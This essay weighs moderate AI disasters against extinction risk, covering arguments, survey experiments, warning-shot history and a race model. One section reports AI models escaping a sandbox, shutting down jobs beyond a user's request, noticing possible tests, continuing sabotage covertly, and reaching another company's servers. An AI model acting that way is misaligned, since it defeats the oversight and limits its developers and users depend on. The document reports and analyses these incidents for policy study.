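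Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research could show that it was zero all along. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider catastrophic misalignment (a disaster caused by AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user) speculative in this sense. They argue that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at less important jobs long before anyone trusted it with dangerous ones.

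"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, job losses, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press are far more important than the catastrophic risks. The paper therefore does not replace extinction with computer worms and blackouts as the main concern. It also does not dismiss extinction entirely, since it calls for more research to reduce the uncertainty and for governments to be ready to change course.

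Events in 2026 have tested parts of this view. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to catch such failures during testing, but OpenAI's agents misbehaved during testing and still reached another company's servers. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI spreads slowly relies on cautious firms and regulators, neither of which restrains criminals. They also wrote that AI for finding flaws tends to favour defenders, but AI can now turn a published patch into an exploit long before most users install the patch. However, OpenAI did stop its agents, and better isolation and monitoring, which are ordinary engineering of the kind they recommend, would have helped.

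The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the view more broadly. It disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people can stay safe by controlling AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. The disagreement about extinction is therefore largely about how capable AI will become and how soon, which the record of past cyberattacks can't settle.

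### Misuse and loss of control

Another version of the objection is that talk of criminals and hostile states hides the risk from AI itself. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), Verma and Tkeshelashvili argue that policymakers should treat Mythos mainly as evidence about loss of control. They ask what a very capable model will do when given a hard goal, some freedom and imperfect restrictions.

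Their evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's own account of the model. An earlier version escaped a restricted environment and then published details of how it did it. Another time, a user asked the model to end one job and it shut down others as well. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. AISI found that Mythos Preview did not start sabotaging research on its own. But when researchers placed it partway through sabotage, it continued twice as often as earlier models, usually covertly.

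Anthropic says nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. It describes Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, but also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk, because a more capable model can do more harm when it fails.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili published this argument in April 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face in July supports it. A safeguard that only looks for malicious users would miss an agent that goes beyond its task on its own. Still, loss of control can happen at any scale, and the known cases did little damage. These cases are a reason to look for loss of control within the intermediate range as well as beyond it, but don't by themselves show that extinction should take priority.

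### When smaller harms add up

Moderate disasters might also lead to extinction or a permanent collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive route, in which a superintelligent AI causes a sudden catastrophe, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents at once. Already unstable markets collapse, and riots follow. People who no longer trust what they read can't agree on a response. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

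Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points out how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. But society also recovered from COVID-19, which caused between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths according to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay. The weakest part of her argument is the step from worldwide disruption to permanent collapse. She gives no probability for that step and suggests using simulations to study how the harms would interact.

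The trigger in her story is also hard to bring about, since an attack on three continents would need even more coordination than a week-long blackout of the US grid. But the argument depends on whether society recovers between one disaster and the next, not on that particular trigger. After the CrowdStrike outage, nearly all the affected computers were working again within two weeks, which left little lasting weakness for another disaster to make worse. Trust in elections or the news, once lost, might take much longer to recover, and it is harder to measure.

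*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the more modest claim that the harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse without causing a catastrophe themselves. For example, a cyberattack could increase distrust between two nuclear powers. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that slow, widespread harms matter more than a sudden AI takeover, but they think such harms are unlikely to be existential.

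If Kasirzadeh is even partly right, someone who cares mainly about extinction has a reason to work on preventing moderate disasters too. She proposes separate bodies to watch for growing weaknesses in each sector and share what they find, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks in reply why people shouldn't care about both. Whether people can care about both is partly an empirical question. Most of the evidence compares concern about extinction with concern about present harms such as biased decisions, so it applies only indirectly to computer worms and blackouts.

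Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024, one with 3,000 people in the United States, one with 3,000 split equally between the United States and Britain, and one with 4,800 in the United States. Participants saw five news headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed people's answers relative to the control group. "Not significant" means the change could easily be chance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they ran.

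| Question | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause existential harm? (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| Could AI cause immediate harms? (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 (not significant) |
| How likely are immediate harms? (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| How serious would immediate harms be? (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42 (just short of significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

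The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. Only one result, the fall of 0.42, suggested distraction, and it did not recur in the larger third study. In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, but reading five headlines is very different from following the news for years. The published tests also don't measure whether talk of smaller harms reduces concern about extinction, which is what this objection alleges. It is also easier for a person to worry about two problems than for a ministry to fund work on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators'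 attention. It cites other researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the claim that talk of extinction distracts people by creating hype and investment. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did increase investment, that would not necessarily take effort away from addressing present harms.

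A later study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to relate to dangers nobody has experienced. The study didn't measure whether concern about one risk displaces concern about another. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that everyday worries will create demand for regulation that also reduces the larger risks. That would work only for rules that cover both, and a law to protect children from chatbots might do nothing about an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

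Experts don't seem to agree on a single top concern either. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the most common top concerns after weapons and cyberattacks were the concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%).

### What people learn from disasters they survive

The research group AI Impacts defines a warning shot as a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by increasing concern. The definition includes this hoped-for benefit, but people may learn the wrong lesson from a catastrophe, or none.

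The early worms are the most encouraging precedent. The dataset that Halstead and Righetti use lists 13 major worms from 1999 to 2004 and only four since. According to Threatpost's *Slammed And Blasted A Decade Ago, Microsoft Got Serious About Security*, in 2001 Microsoft had no security response centre and Windows XP had no default firewall. Microsoft's *Sasser Worm Anniversary MSRC Learnings* (2005) describes how the company reviewed its response after each outbreak and wrote its first incident response plan because of the Slammer worm. By 2004, Microsoft's new email filter was blocking more than 90% of spam, which mattered because most early worms spread by email.

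But these were favourable conditions for learning. The attacks came often, the fixes were fairly cheap, and one company could change the software that most victims used. Nobody had to stop doing anything profitable. The improvements also didn't prevent WannaCry, which spread through computers whose owners hadn't installed a patch. The improvements made one kind of attack harder, but that doesn't mean a bad worm would make anyone build advanced AI more carefully.

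Treaties have been harder to get. The newsletter The Option Space finds that past disasters led to international agreements mainly when the groundwork already existed. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to reforms in the United States but no treaty, because the harm did not cross borders. After Chernobyl in 1986, governments agreed on two binding treaties within five months. Fallout had spread across Europe, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and the standing to draft them. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 led to a treaty in two years, partly because the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes for the gases that caused it.

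An AI-built worm would meet some of these conditions because it would cross borders within hours. But no international agency for AI has a comparable role, and investigators might struggle to show how much AI had contributed. The smaller disasters still had some value. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up a body to inspect its own plants, and that body became the model for an international one after Chernobyl.

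Living through moderate disasters may also lead people to believe that AI disasters are survivable. But people can only look back on disasters that somebody survived, so a long record of recoveries would exist whether or not extinction was likely. COVID-19 suggests that even millions of deaths may not be enough to change policy. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* points out that governments have since done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment, monitor wastewater or improve indoor air.

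### Why a warning may not slow AI development

The same essay, whose writers want an immediate halt to work on more general AI, doubts that a cyberattack on infrastructure would win them support. Attacks have been getting worse gradually, so people may get used to them. If a hostile state were responsible, the public would blame that state more than the technology. And the obvious response to AI-enabled hacking is to give defenders more AI. Reactions to the events of 2026 partly fit this prediction. The companies that published a joint warning in August asked for stronger defences, and OpenAI offered its tools to Ukraine. But the attack on Hugging Face also led to some restraint, as OpenAI suspended some of its training afterwards.

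Competition could also make a warning less effective. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build advanced AI using game theory. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two companies are racing. The winner gains 100 and the loser gains nothing, but whoever wins, there is a 10% chance of a disaster in which each loses 1,000. The expected payoff is 100 − 100 = 0 for the winner and −100 for the loser, so winning is worth 100 more than losing. If a warning shot convinces both companies that each would lose 2,000 in a disaster, the expected payoffs fall to −100 and −200. Winning is still worth 100 more, so both have as much reason to race as before.

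The warning can speed up the race if each company thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose each puts the chance of disaster at 10% if it wins and 20% if its rival wins. The warning then raises the value of winning over losing from 200 to 300.

This result depends on the race continuing. In the example with equal risks, both companies would be better off after the warning if neither built the AI, so an agreement they could trust would appeal to both. In the model, a disaster severe enough to make governments impose liability could also change the companies' behaviour. The campaigner Holly Elmore argues in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025) that regulation cannot come from disasters alone.

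The effect of a moderate disaster on the risk of extinction therefore depends a good deal on which policies are ready when it happens, and some of those policies conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor favour making powerful AI widely available, including through open models, so that defenders can use it and no single company controls all of it. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to contain. Restricting the most powerful models might help with containment, but it would concentrate power and leave many defenders with weaker tools. Reporting rules, early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers avoid this conflict, because they would help against both a criminal's worm and an AI system that its developer can't control.
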